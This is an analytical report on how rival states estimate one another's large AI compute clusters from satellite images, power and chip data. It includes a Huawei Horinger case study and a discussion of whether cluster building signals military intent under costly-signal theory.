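# Large Visible Compute Clusters as Signals of Intent in Great-Power AI Competition

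## What a large compute cluster is and why rival states watch it

A compute cluster is a large group of AI chips linked so that they can work on one job, usually on a single data centre campus. The biggest clusters now draw as much electricity as a city. They take a year or more to build, and satellites can photograph the construction. The United States and China both treat AI as a source of economic and military strength, and each can use satellite images to estimate roughly how big the other's clusters are. It is much less clear whether they can also learn what a cluster is for, such as selling chatbot subscriptions or preparing for a war. Governments may still act on their guesses by building more themselves, threatening the other side's sites or proposing limits that both sides could check.

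### Chips, clusters and campuses

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple sums at once, and running an AI model consists almost entirely of such sums. Much of what the public knows about this hardware comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps open databases of AI chips and the buildings that hold them. Nvidia designs the best-known chips, and Google, Amazon and China's Huawei design their own. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a single chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, roughly what a microwave oven uses. A leading AI company wants hundreds of thousands of these chips.

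The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a model by running an enormous amount of text and other data through the chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers as they go. Inference is running the finished model for users. The chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results, so companies prefer to have them in one place. They can spread a run over several sites, but then more can go wrong. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need several hundred thousand years to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's AI company. Inference takes little computing per question, but a popular model answers questions from millions of people all day. The same chips can do either job, and one site can do both at once.

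All of that electricity ends up as heat. Engineers pack the chips tightly so that data has only a short way to travel. One of Nvidia's standard cabinets, a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a cabinet in an ordinary data centre. Blowing air over the chips cannot carry that much heat away, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water. The water carries the heat out to chillers or cooling towers, which have to stand in the open air. That is why a big AI site has rows of fan-topped machines beside its long halls or on their roofs. It also has a line of backup generators and a substation close by. Epoch AI concludes that a project of this kind is much harder to hide than the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, and that the popular comparison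 between the two is therefore a poor one.

One exception is Amazon's standard building, which has no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI acknowledges this gap in its *Methodology* but expects the design to become less workable as the heat per square metre rises.

A campus is the whole site. Epoch AI counts several buildings as one data centre if they share an operator or hardware owner and are within roughly 10 kilometres of each other, even if no network connects them. Adding up the halls on a campus therefore does not show that all the chips inside can work on one job.

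### How many chips fit in 100 megawatts

Analysts describe these sites in two units, IT power and H100-equivalents. IT power is the electrical power available to the computers in a data centre, excluding cooling and other overheads. The whole facility needs 20 to 50% more. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to this unit by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations (fast, low-precision arithmetic that AI models tolerate well) by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The rates come from specification sheets, and performance in real use can differ.

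Suppose that a site has 100 megawatts of IT power and holds nothing but H100s. NVIDIA rates its eight-chip H100 server at a maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Network switches and other equipment between the servers add about 14%, by the factor that Epoch AI uses. So:

100,000 kW ÷ (1.275 kW × 1.14) ≈ 69,000 chips

If the 100 megawatts covered the whole facility, and cooling and losses added 40% to the IT power, the answer would drop to about 49,000. So it matters whether a headline figure refers to IT power or total facility power.

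Which chips a site uses matters even more. Dividing Epoch AI's capacity estimates by its power estimates gives about 118,000 H100-equivalents per 100 megawatts at Colossus 2, the largest American site. The same calculation gives about 48,000 at the Inner Mongolian campus that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes, where Huawei runs its own chips. Colossus 2 therefore gets about two and a half times as much computing from the same amount of electricity.

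### Who has the computing power

Private companies own the largest American sites, and often rent them to other companies. Epoch AI gave these estimates for the top five at the end of November 2026:

| Site | Owner | Users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
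| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The city of San Diego, for comparison, uses about 800 megawatts on average. The ranking changes quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more computing per watt.

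China's known sites are much smaller. Epoch AI put the internet company Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, less than a tenth of Colossus 2 today. The main project in the Gulf is Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI. Epoch AI projected in mid-2026 that it would reach 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million at the start of 2028, more than any site has now. The largest site outside the United States on the same mid-2026 list was in Malaysia. It had about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI listed no owner or user for it.

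A list of known sites is a poor basis for national totals. Epoch AI estimates that its own list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, so it also tracks chips through customs records and production data. Using this method, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. A somewhat older estimate in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives the United States about three-quarters of advanced AI clusters in 2025 and China 14%. The two estimates count different things, so the lower Chinese figure is not evidence that China has lost ground.

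The estimate of the American share is fairly solid, but the Chinese estimate is much less certain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is thin and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. The gap between the low and high smuggling estimates is nearly 8% of that total, not much less than China's whole estimated share.

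Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on Epoch AI's data about who owns the chips, estimates that China has about 11% of AI capacity measured in gigawatts. That is close to the 10% above, but the gap between China's share of the power and its share of the computing should widen as it installs more of Huawei's chips, which do less computing per watt.

Statistics for all data centres are a worse guide, since they include buildings that store files, host websites and run banks' accounts. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, puts their combined share of the world's electricity use at 1.5% in 2025. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, yet fewer than a hundred sites worldwide make up the 46% on Epoch AI's list. A country can have a great deal of data centre power and few AI chips. China would be well ahead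 if measured by electricity generation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that it generated nearly two and a half times as much as the United States in 2024. But Chinese builders are limited more by chips than by power, while the reverse is true of American builders.

### Why governments count it

Washington has acted as if AI chips were a strategic good since at least October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced ones to China. It tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, then loosened them in part later that year. Beijing has set itself targets. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, describes a state programme to move computing work to data centres in China's west, which aimed to raise national capacity to 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion operations a second, in 2025. (The target is in 32-bit arithmetic, which does not convert neatly into H100-equivalents.)

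One argument for treating computing capacity as national power is that it is easy to count and control. Skilled people move and data can be copied, but a chip sits in one place, and only a few companies can make it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want democracies to build more of this infrastructure together, add that a government can expand computing capacity faster than it can train a generation of researchers. They also argue that a state that trains and runs its defence models on its own soil keeps control of the models and the data, while a state that rents computing abroad could lose access in a crisis.

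Some military work needs computing on this scale. An intelligence service that wants a model to examine every satellite photograph and intercepted message it collects needs an enormous amount of computing for inference. So does a cyber command that runs thousands of copies of a model to search for flaws in an adversary's software. Planners who want to simulate a campaign many thousands of times would use whatever capacity they could get. By contrast, a small model on a chip aboard a single drone can steer it, once a cluster has trained the model.

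Computing capacity is only a rough measure of power, however. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a country hosting a foreign company's computing does not automatically control that company's models. Better methods can also substitute for hardware. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which is nearly 90 times smaller than Grok 4 but does about as well on several tests, largely because its makers chose their training data carefully. A country's total capacity is also not necessarily devoted to a single national project. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that most of the world's AI computing probably goes to users other than the leading AI companies.

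Still, a rival government has few better things to count than large clusters, and they take long enough to build that it has time to count them. The large American sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) take between one and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a full gigawatt. A site's purpose is harder to see. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, the older neighbour of Colossus 2, but its competitor Anthropic uses it, and an observer could not tell that from the roof. The data centre company QTS is building a campus at Cedar Rapids, Iowa. In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected this campus to become the largest in the world late in 2027, with 3.5 million H100-equivalents, but had no name to list for its user. An intelligence agency has better cameras and other sources, but it also has to work out what, if anything, the building shows about its purpose.

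## How satellite images are turned into estimates of computing power

Satellite images don't show the chips inside a data center, so analysts estimate their number from the cooling equipment outside. They use the equipment to estimate how much heat the building can shed, then how much electricity its computers can draw, and then roughly how many chips it holds. Each step requires an assumption, and some assumptions are much safer than others. Most of what outsiders know about the accuracy of these estimates comes from Epoch AI, which publishes its version of the method and some of its mistakes. Intelligence agencies presumably do something similar with sharper images, but they do not publish the results.

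### Finding a site and reading its layout

Most sites appear in the news before anyone looks for them in satellite images. Epoch AI collects leads from company announcements, newspapers, social media and other databases, then uses images to find the exact plot. For example, its staff learned from press reports that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they already knew what an Amazon data centre in Indiana looked like. They have also found some sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while searching for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

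The analyst then has to rule out a warehouse or a factory. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the visual clues. A data hall is usually the largest building in the area and has a flat, pale roof. A similar building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. A data hall also has cooling fans, backup generators and a substation. From above, the generators look like rows of plain oblong boxes. Some sites also have gas turbines, which are larger and have round exhaust stacks. In the United States the substation is an open grey lot full of steel frames and transformers, but in China it is often inside its own building, with only the cables showing.

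How much of this an analyst can see depends on the resolution, meaning the width of ground that one pixel covers.

| What the analyst looks for | Pixel size | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing, new buildings | 10 m | Sentinel-2, a free European satellite service |
| Halls, substations, turbines, generators | 50 cm or finer | Commercial images |
| Type of cooling unit, number of fans | 30 cm or finer | Commercial images |
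| Heat from chillers and substations | 3.5 m | Commercial thermal images |

Free satellite images are frequent and good enough to date the stages of construction. A recent sharp image costs from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Governments can easily afford this, but the expense is a nuisance for volunteers.

Permit applications can supply some details that satellite images don't show. A data centre in the United States normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application lists how many there are and how much power each can supply. Some applications include blueprints. Rules on publishing such documents vary widely between countries, so an analyst studying a site in China usually has to rely more on the images.

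### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI pays a lot of attention to fans because a data centre's cooling has to match its power supply. Epoch researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that power is the first thing the team wants to know about a site and often what it knows least about.

To get from fans to power, Epoch AI gathered the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. Cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating water, need a different model from air-cooled chillers, which blow air across coils of refrigerant. The rest is arithmetic:

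IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. To estimate the facility's total power, Epoch AI multiplies the IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information about the site.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, the model estimates a total of 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion. The heat must be between the IT power and the power of the whole facility, which for Google is about 1.2 times the IT power, so the computers in that building can draw roughly 175 to 210 megawatts.

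The same cooling unit can remove up to twice as much heat as Epoch AI's model predicts, or as little as half, depending on how its owner runs it, and satellite images don't show how fast its fans are turning. The errors have been smaller in cases where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, with the model's estimates falling between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model partly to fit those same cases. More broadly, Epoch AI estimates that an IT power figure will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

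Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which look similar to cooling towers from above. The size of the error exposed the mistake, but a smaller error might have gone unnoticed.

Analysts can also use substations to check estimates of a site's power capacity. At Colossus, the older of the two big Memphis sites, the local utility had published a satellite image labelled with the capacities of two substations, 8 and 150 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists noticed a third, about the same size as the larger one, and inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's announcements. An estimate based on the site's cooling equipment had ranged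 from 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published capacity of 300. The substation method worked better here, but only because the utility had published the capacity of a similar substation nearby.

### From megawatts to chips

Converting IT power into H100-equivalents takes simple arithmetic, but the analyst has to know which chip the building contains, and satellite images can't show that at any resolution.

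Epoch AI uses sales records to estimate which chips a building holds. It assumes that a company fills a new building with the chips it was buying about three months earlier. On that assumption, a Google building that opened in early 2026 would hold a mixture of two generations of Google's own chips, and a Microsoft building from spring 2025 would hold Nvidia's B200. A wrong guess about the chips can cause a larger error than the estimate of electrical power usually does. The chips at Colossus 2 and those at Horinger, for example, differ by a factor of about two and a half in computing per megawatt.

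Estimates are much easier to make when the owner publishes figures. The estimate for Colossus 2 rests largely on SpaceX's S-1 filing, the document an American company submits before selling shares to the public. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the filing gives about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 megawatts for the first cluster on the site. Epoch AI adds its usual 14% for networking and other equipment and gets 239 megawatts of IT power. For June 2026 the same approach gave 946 megawatts, while the visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts and the power plant about 900. The filing had described the last part of that capacity as a coming expansion, but the images gave Epoch AI reason to think the company had carried it out.

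OpenAI's site at Abilene shows how much the methods' results can differ even with good information. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei has built one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, but no share prospectus lists its chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) therefore relies mainly on satellite images of the roofs, along with some information from Huawei's documents and local announcements.

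The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the South and West zones, the roofs carry dense rows of cooling towers and chillers. In the North zone, one of two buildings pictured in August 2026 had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the other had no cooling equipment that the analysts could see. Neither roof had changed for at least six months, so the builders were unlikely to be still installing equipment. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power as ordinary servers in the same space, and buildings with so little cooling could hardly run them. Cottier and Bye therefore left out the whole North zone, which an estimate based on floor space would have included.

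That left four buildings, two in the South zone and two in the West, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. Three of them appeared to be running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts". A satellite camera records the different colours at slightly different moments, so only a moving blade appears in a different place in each colour. Epoch AI also noted the cars parked in front of one building.

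The fourth building looked finished by August, but there was no sign that its fans were running. According to a local government notice, the building passed a completion check around 23 September. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing the servers, so it expects the building to start running in late December 2026.

An operating building may still have empty racks. Reported occupancy across the wider Horinger New Area, the development zone that contains the campus, is about 76%. Applying that rate to the 286 megawatts reduces the estimate to about 216 megawatts, and excluding the fourth building reduces it further to 170.

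Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had used its own chips and installed them four months after sale. The first building opened in mid-2025, so it would have some older Ascend 910Bs along with newer 910Cs, and the later buildings would have only 910Cs. They estimated a total of about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip. Based on Huawei's disclosures, a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100. The resulting estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

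Epoch AI's general error margins give a rough explanation of why the interval is so wide. If 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and the errors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, then 90% are within a factor of about 1.54. Uncertainty about power alone would then stretch 81,000 into a range of roughly 53,000 to 125,000, which is nearly two-thirds of the published interval, measured as a ratio. Power's true share of the interval may well be larger, because the 1.4 applies to a mostly American database with plenty of permits and company figures. If the cooling model were off by a factor of two in either direction, the extreme case, that error alone could produce a range as wide as the published one.

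Occupancy is probably the next largest uncertainty. The 76% figure covers the whole area, and Huawei's halls could be fuller or emptier. The same calculation would give about 107,000 H100-equivalents if they were full and about 53,000 if they were half full. The mix of the two Ascend chips matters much less, since the older one accounts for only about 7% of the total number. At a site whose owner buys chips from several suppliers, or buys smuggled ones, the choice of chip could easily become the largest uncertainty.

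Cottier and Bye checked the estimate against chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would hold about 11% of them, which is believable. But the test is weak, because even the top of the interval would require only about a fifth of the chips, which is not absurd either.

Epoch AI had also lowered the estimate shortly before the study came out. Its public change log, *AI data centers updates*, shows that it cut the figure from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents on 6 November, when it reduced its power estimate from 184 to 170 megawatts and added the older chips to the calculation. The change is small relative to the interval, but it is a reason not to treat the estimate as accurate to the nearest thousand.

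Cottier and Bye estimated that Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing capacity of Horinger, based on a figure of 1.1 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. The newer figure of 1,475,000 raises the ratio to about 18. Even if Horinger's capacity is at the top of its estimated interval, Colossus 2 would still be more than ten times larger.

The ranking within China is less certain. After a broad search of the main data centre regions, Cottier and Bye name only two Chinese sites as likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one belonging to the data centre company VNET and the other to Huawei. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's January figure of about 130,000 H100-equivalents for Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei. Differences of this size are well within the error bars, so the estimates don't reliably show which Chinese site ranks first.

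Forecasts involve more guesswork. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when one more building opens. That building was under construction in August 2026, and Epoch AI estimated its opening date from how long earlier buildings had taken to build. According to one report, the campus could grow to as many as 50 buildings, but nothing visible on the ground confirms this.

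### What companies announce and what they have built

Satellite images are most useful for checking whether a building exists yet. The clearest example is in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the Emirati company Khazna is building a data centre with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's announcements with images from May 2024 to November 2025.

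A free Sentinel-2 image supports Khazna's first announcement, made on 15 October 2024, that it had broken ground. The image, taken the day before, shows the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed earth. Khazna also promised that the facility would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, which was ambitious because such projects usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

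On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end. The 18-day gap is short but leaves some doubt about whether the announcement was wrong. Later images reduce that doubt, since they show foundation work continuing in late May and June and the metal frames only nearing completion in late August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but also suggests that the press release may have been optimistic, or timed to make the project look further along. We cannot tell from the images which explanation is correct.

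The April announcement also moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, more than a year after the original opening date. The satellite images fit this schedule much better than the original one.

On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Satellite images showed enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI estimated that the site was using 239 megawatts of IT power that week. By Epoch AI's figures, IT power passed a gigawatt in November. The whole facility, including cooling and other overheads, had probably passed it by the summer. Musk's announcement was therefore about five to ten months early, depending on whether he meant the power of the whole facility or IT power alone.

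A rival who believed either company would have thought its project was further along than it was. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and both involve companies with customers and investors to impress. A government project might have reasons to announce less than it had built.

Satellite images also show delays that nobody has announced. Epoch AI saw that construction had paused on the second phase of Fairwater in Wisconsin in January 2025, and concluded that it would take longer than planned. Commercial firms sell this kind of monitoring to investors. In *The Unseen Progress*, the satellite analysis company SynMax compares old and new images of a Google campus at Council Bluffs, Iowa, and looks for vehicles in the car parks. Vehicles are a useful sign of progress during construction, but afterwards, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, they mostly show that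 staff are at work.

### What the pictures leave out

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on computing and AI policy, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought it was difficult to extract the number of chips, the type of chip or the power consumption. They now look too pessimistic about power, since estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4, which is close enough to tell a 200-megawatt site from a gigawatt one. They were largely right that chips are hard to assess from images, and later researchers have worked around this by using sales data and company filings. A state that bought chips secretly, or moved them between sites, would make the chip estimates less reliable without changing anything visible on the roof.

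A hall that has no roof yet is a partial exception. Its foundations can show where the rows of racks will go, which could help an analyst estimate how many racks it will hold. Once the roof is on, this layout is visible only in archived images.

Satellite images do not show what the computers are doing, because the cooling fans turn in the same way for training, inference or weather forecasting. Cooling equipment indicates the most that a site can run, but data centres on average use only 60 to 80% of their capacity, because some machines are idle or down for maintenance. The tenant is just as hard to identify, since contracts between AI companies and their landlords are often secret.

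Thermal cameras could help with the narrower question of whether a finished building is running. They record infrared radiation, which makes warm equipment stand out from its surroundings. SatVu, a British company, advertises images with 3.5-metre pixels in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026). It tells investors that they can see which chillers and substations are working, sometimes days or weeks before an operator announces that a site has opened. That would be better than waiting for an image that happens to show a fan moving.

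The public evidence is still thin, though. SatVu's main example is an image of a bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas, taken by a satellite whose camera has since failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. A replacement was launched on 30 March 2026. Its first images, in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), are of energy sites, including a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. These images are encouraging for thermal monitoring in general, but they don't provide a way to convert a roof's temperature into megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research.

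Cloud blocks thermal infrared much as it blocks visible light, so SatVu's promise of monitoring regardless of the weather is overstated. Bitcoin machines and AI chips both turn electricity into heat, and a thermal image such as the Rockdale one records only the heat, so better cameras will not show which kind of machine produced it.

The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find large data centres they don't already know about, because the buildings are too generic, and it regards automatic detection as mostly an idea for now. Epoch AI's discovery in Mississippi does not really contradict this, since its staff knew which county to search and whose buildings to look for. Sites under 100 megawatts are even harder to find because they can fit into ordinary commercial buildings, and together they could hold a good deal of computing power. It is harder still to say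 whether inspectors could find an undeclared site, because the state would be trying to hide it.

Coverage has improved quickly. When Epoch AI opened its database in November 2025, it covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. It now covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and an estimated 46% of the global total. Most of the sites are still in the United States, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to make the database more geographically balanced. The database leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024.

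Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count, for the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers more than 1,000 facilities and comes to over 24 gigawatts, including data centres that do no AI work. They say the estimates differ partly because most of the sources are in Chinese, several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and the biggest tenant, ByteDance, is a private company that rents nearly all its space. Builders in China also routinely finish a 100-megawatt facility in less than a year, so an analyst who checks a region only once a year could miss the entire construction.

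## When a construction project is evidence of intent

A satellite estimate of a rival's computing power is evidence of the rival's capability. What the rival intends to do with that power is a separate question, and it is easy to mistake a good estimate of capability for an answer about intent.

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), sorts states' intentions into three kinds. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power beyond its borders. An opportunistic state would like more power but won't pursue it when the likely losses look high. A status quo state only wants to keep the position it has. Large clusters make the opportunistic kind especially hard to judge. A government could encourage companies to build them for ordinary economic reasons, with no secret military plan for an observer to discover, and then find a military use for them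 three years later.

### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence about what a state will do. A signal is an act meant to tell others about the actor's intentions, which a dishonest state can usually send as easily as an honest one. An index is behaviour that observers trust because they think it is hard to fake. A minister's announcement that a new port is for container ships is a signal, while the depth of the harbour is an index of which ships could use it.

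Jervis took part of this from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied how people manage the way others see them. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of Jervis, contrasts signals sent "on the cheap" with indices, which require too much of the actor to be sent that way or are too closely tied to the actor's characteristics.

A large cluster is a good index of capability because it is expensive to fake. Even an empty hall would need chillers and substations to be convincing, and these are a good part of the cost of a real data centre. Whether the cluster is also an index of intent depends on what the observer already believes about the link between clusters and military plans. Yarhi-Milo, following Jervis, gives the example of unrest in a rival country. An official who believes that leaders start wars to distract an angry public will treat the unrest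 as an index of coming aggression, while a colleague who doesn't believe this will learn nothing from it. Similarly, an official who thinks that technology companies carry out their government's wishes will treat a new campus as evidence about the government.

Most of the big clusters belong to companies whose messages are mainly for customers and investors. Elon Musk's premature announcement of a gigawatt at Colossus 2 was a signal in Jervis's sense, but foreign governments were probably not its main audience. The building itself is an index of how much demand for AI the company expects. It is evidence about the state only to the extent that the state ordered the project, paid for it or has reserved the use of it.

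Rival governments may not distinguish between American AI companies and the American government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries about advanced AI, gives three reasons. First, the government can buy what it wants from companies that stay independent, and the Pentagon has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Second, the government could draw closer to the companies later. Third, a rival could misjudge how close they are. The study cites research on how Chinese military researchers discussed AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The Chinese researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, although DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

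However, American military demand on the scale of these awards can't explain why companies build the largest clusters, because even several times $200 million is a small fraction of the cost of one.

### What a price of tens of billions of dollars proves

The theory of costly signals offers a way to test whether spending tens of billions of dollars always reflects a very serious purpose. Observers believe a costly signal because an actor without the stated intention would not bear the cost of sending it.

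Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to signal intent. The leader can sink costs, which means spending money or effort up front that can't be recovered. Or the leader can tie hands, by doing something that will bring serious harm only if the state breaks its word. A public threat is the usual example, because voters may punish a leader who makes one and then backs down. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s was looking for a way to make American promises to defend distant allies believable.

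A costly signal has to separate sincere senders from bluffers. Suppose that being believed is worth S to a sincere state and B to a bluffer. A signal with a cost of C separates them only if

B < C ≤ S

If C is below B, the bluffer pays too, and observers learn nothing. If it is above S, nobody pays.

For a cluster, the equivalent of a bluffer is a builder with no military aim. Suppose a campus costs $50 billion and a company expects to earn $60 billion from renting it out, in today's money (both figures are invented). The company would build it even if it had no interest in war. If it expected to earn only $20 billion, the other $30 billion would need an explanation. That could be a military purpose, but it could also be bad forecasting, a subsidy from a government that wants a prestigious industry, or a wish to stop a competitor from getting the chips. The informative figure is therefore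 the loss the builder knowingly accepts, which outsiders know even less about than the number of chips.

Who bears the loss also matters, because shareholders' willingness to lose money is poor evidence of a government's willingness to fight. Troop mobilisation, Fearon's standard example of sinking costs, differs on both counts because the state pays for it and it brings in no commercial revenue.

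A cluster fits the definition badly in other ways. Much of the cost isn't sunk, since the owner can rent out the chips, move them or sell them. Fearon's strict definition also requires that the spending leave the relative value of fighting and giving way unchanged, and a cluster that helped to plan a campaign would change it. (This is a common problem. Fearon found few pure cases, and mobilisation isn't one of them either, because it also improves the odds of winning.)

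The hand-tying test is harder still for a cluster to pass, because there is no promise to break. A company with a new campus is usually committed to the AI business by its obligations to lenders, power suppliers and tenants, which make the project expensive to abandon. A government that has told its public it will lead the world in AI has also committed itself a little, but to leading in AI rather than to using it against a rival. Contracts with civilian customers could even help commit a government to peaceful use, since it would have to compensate or anger those customers if it took over the chips, though in a war it would probably take them over anyway.

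*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of costly signal to the two Fearon had named. It classifies signals by whether the sender bears the cost now or later and whether the sender's later conduct changes that cost, which gives four combinations.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | Nearest thing at a compute cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
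| Sunk | Now | No | Site works that nobody could reuse |
| Installment | Later | No | Fixed payments for power and upkeep |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, breaking the commitment costs more | A public pledge about how the chips will be used |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, carrying out the threat or promise recovers some of the cost | Protection that would pay off only in a war |

Bomb shelters are Quek's example of a reducible cost. They are expensive in peacetime but reduce the harm a war would do, so building them makes a state's threat to fight more believable. Commercial revenue also offsets the cost of a cluster, but it gives a state a reason to build that is unrelated to fighting. The revenue arrives in peacetime and might well stop during a war.

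Quek tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory, and that the threat had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly". They then rated how likely the country was to carry it out. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. The high-cost result may not justify reading a lot into a giant cluster, because Quek's subjects knew what the threat was and how costly it had been. A cluster comes with no threat attached, so an observer has to guess the message before judging whether to believe it. In an earlier game experiment, players to whom Quek had assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents gave way just as often without the signal as with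 it.

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), published by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies the same four kinds of costly signal to AI. It defines a costly signal more narrowly than Fearon does, mentioning only the penalty for backing down, but its list includes costs that the sender bears in any case. Its examples of sunk costs are licensing rules for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities, and its installment costs include accounting tools that track the use of chips in data centres. Nearly all of these examples would be evidence of caution or openness, and none is a cluster built for sheer size.

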